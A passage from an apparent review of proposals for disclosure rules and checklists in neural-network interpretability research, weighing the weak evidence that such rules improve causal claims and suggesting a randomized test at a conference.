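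Lan and colleagues support common guidelines but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They describe two peer-reviewed papers with contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had produced results that could not be compared. Better disclosure might have exposed the difference in methods sooner, but resolving the contradiction took new research. Lan and colleagues therefore propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism after a paper appears, and revise the guidelines as they learn more.

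### Whether such rules change what researchers write

None of these papers provides evidence that disclosure rules make causal claims more accurate. Lin and Liu point to econometrics, where authors normally state the assumptions behind a causal claim, but they don't measure whether this practice reduced false claims. Lan and colleagues cite reporting standards in biology and medicine but don't compare papers from before and after the standards were adopted, and they have not yet tested their platform. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not an accepted standard.

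In Lin and Liu's larger audit, 2 of 7 papers on activation patching used validation scores in place of assumptions under the strict rule, compared with all 6 on sparse autoencoders and all 3 on matching networks to simpler causal models. Lin and Liu suggest that published examples of misleading patches have made researchers in that area more careful. The numbers are very small and come from abstracts, and the seven papers may include some written to expose the problem. If they are right, the difference would be stronger evidence for the value of public criticism than for a disclosure rule.

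The automatic checks on explanations from language models have better support, since they reduced the number of wrong directions, but they test only whether a text matches the scores. A conference could test whether disclosure helps by asking a random half of its authors to complete a short table like the one above. Readers who didn't know which authors had completed it could then compare the claims in the full papers with the evidence.
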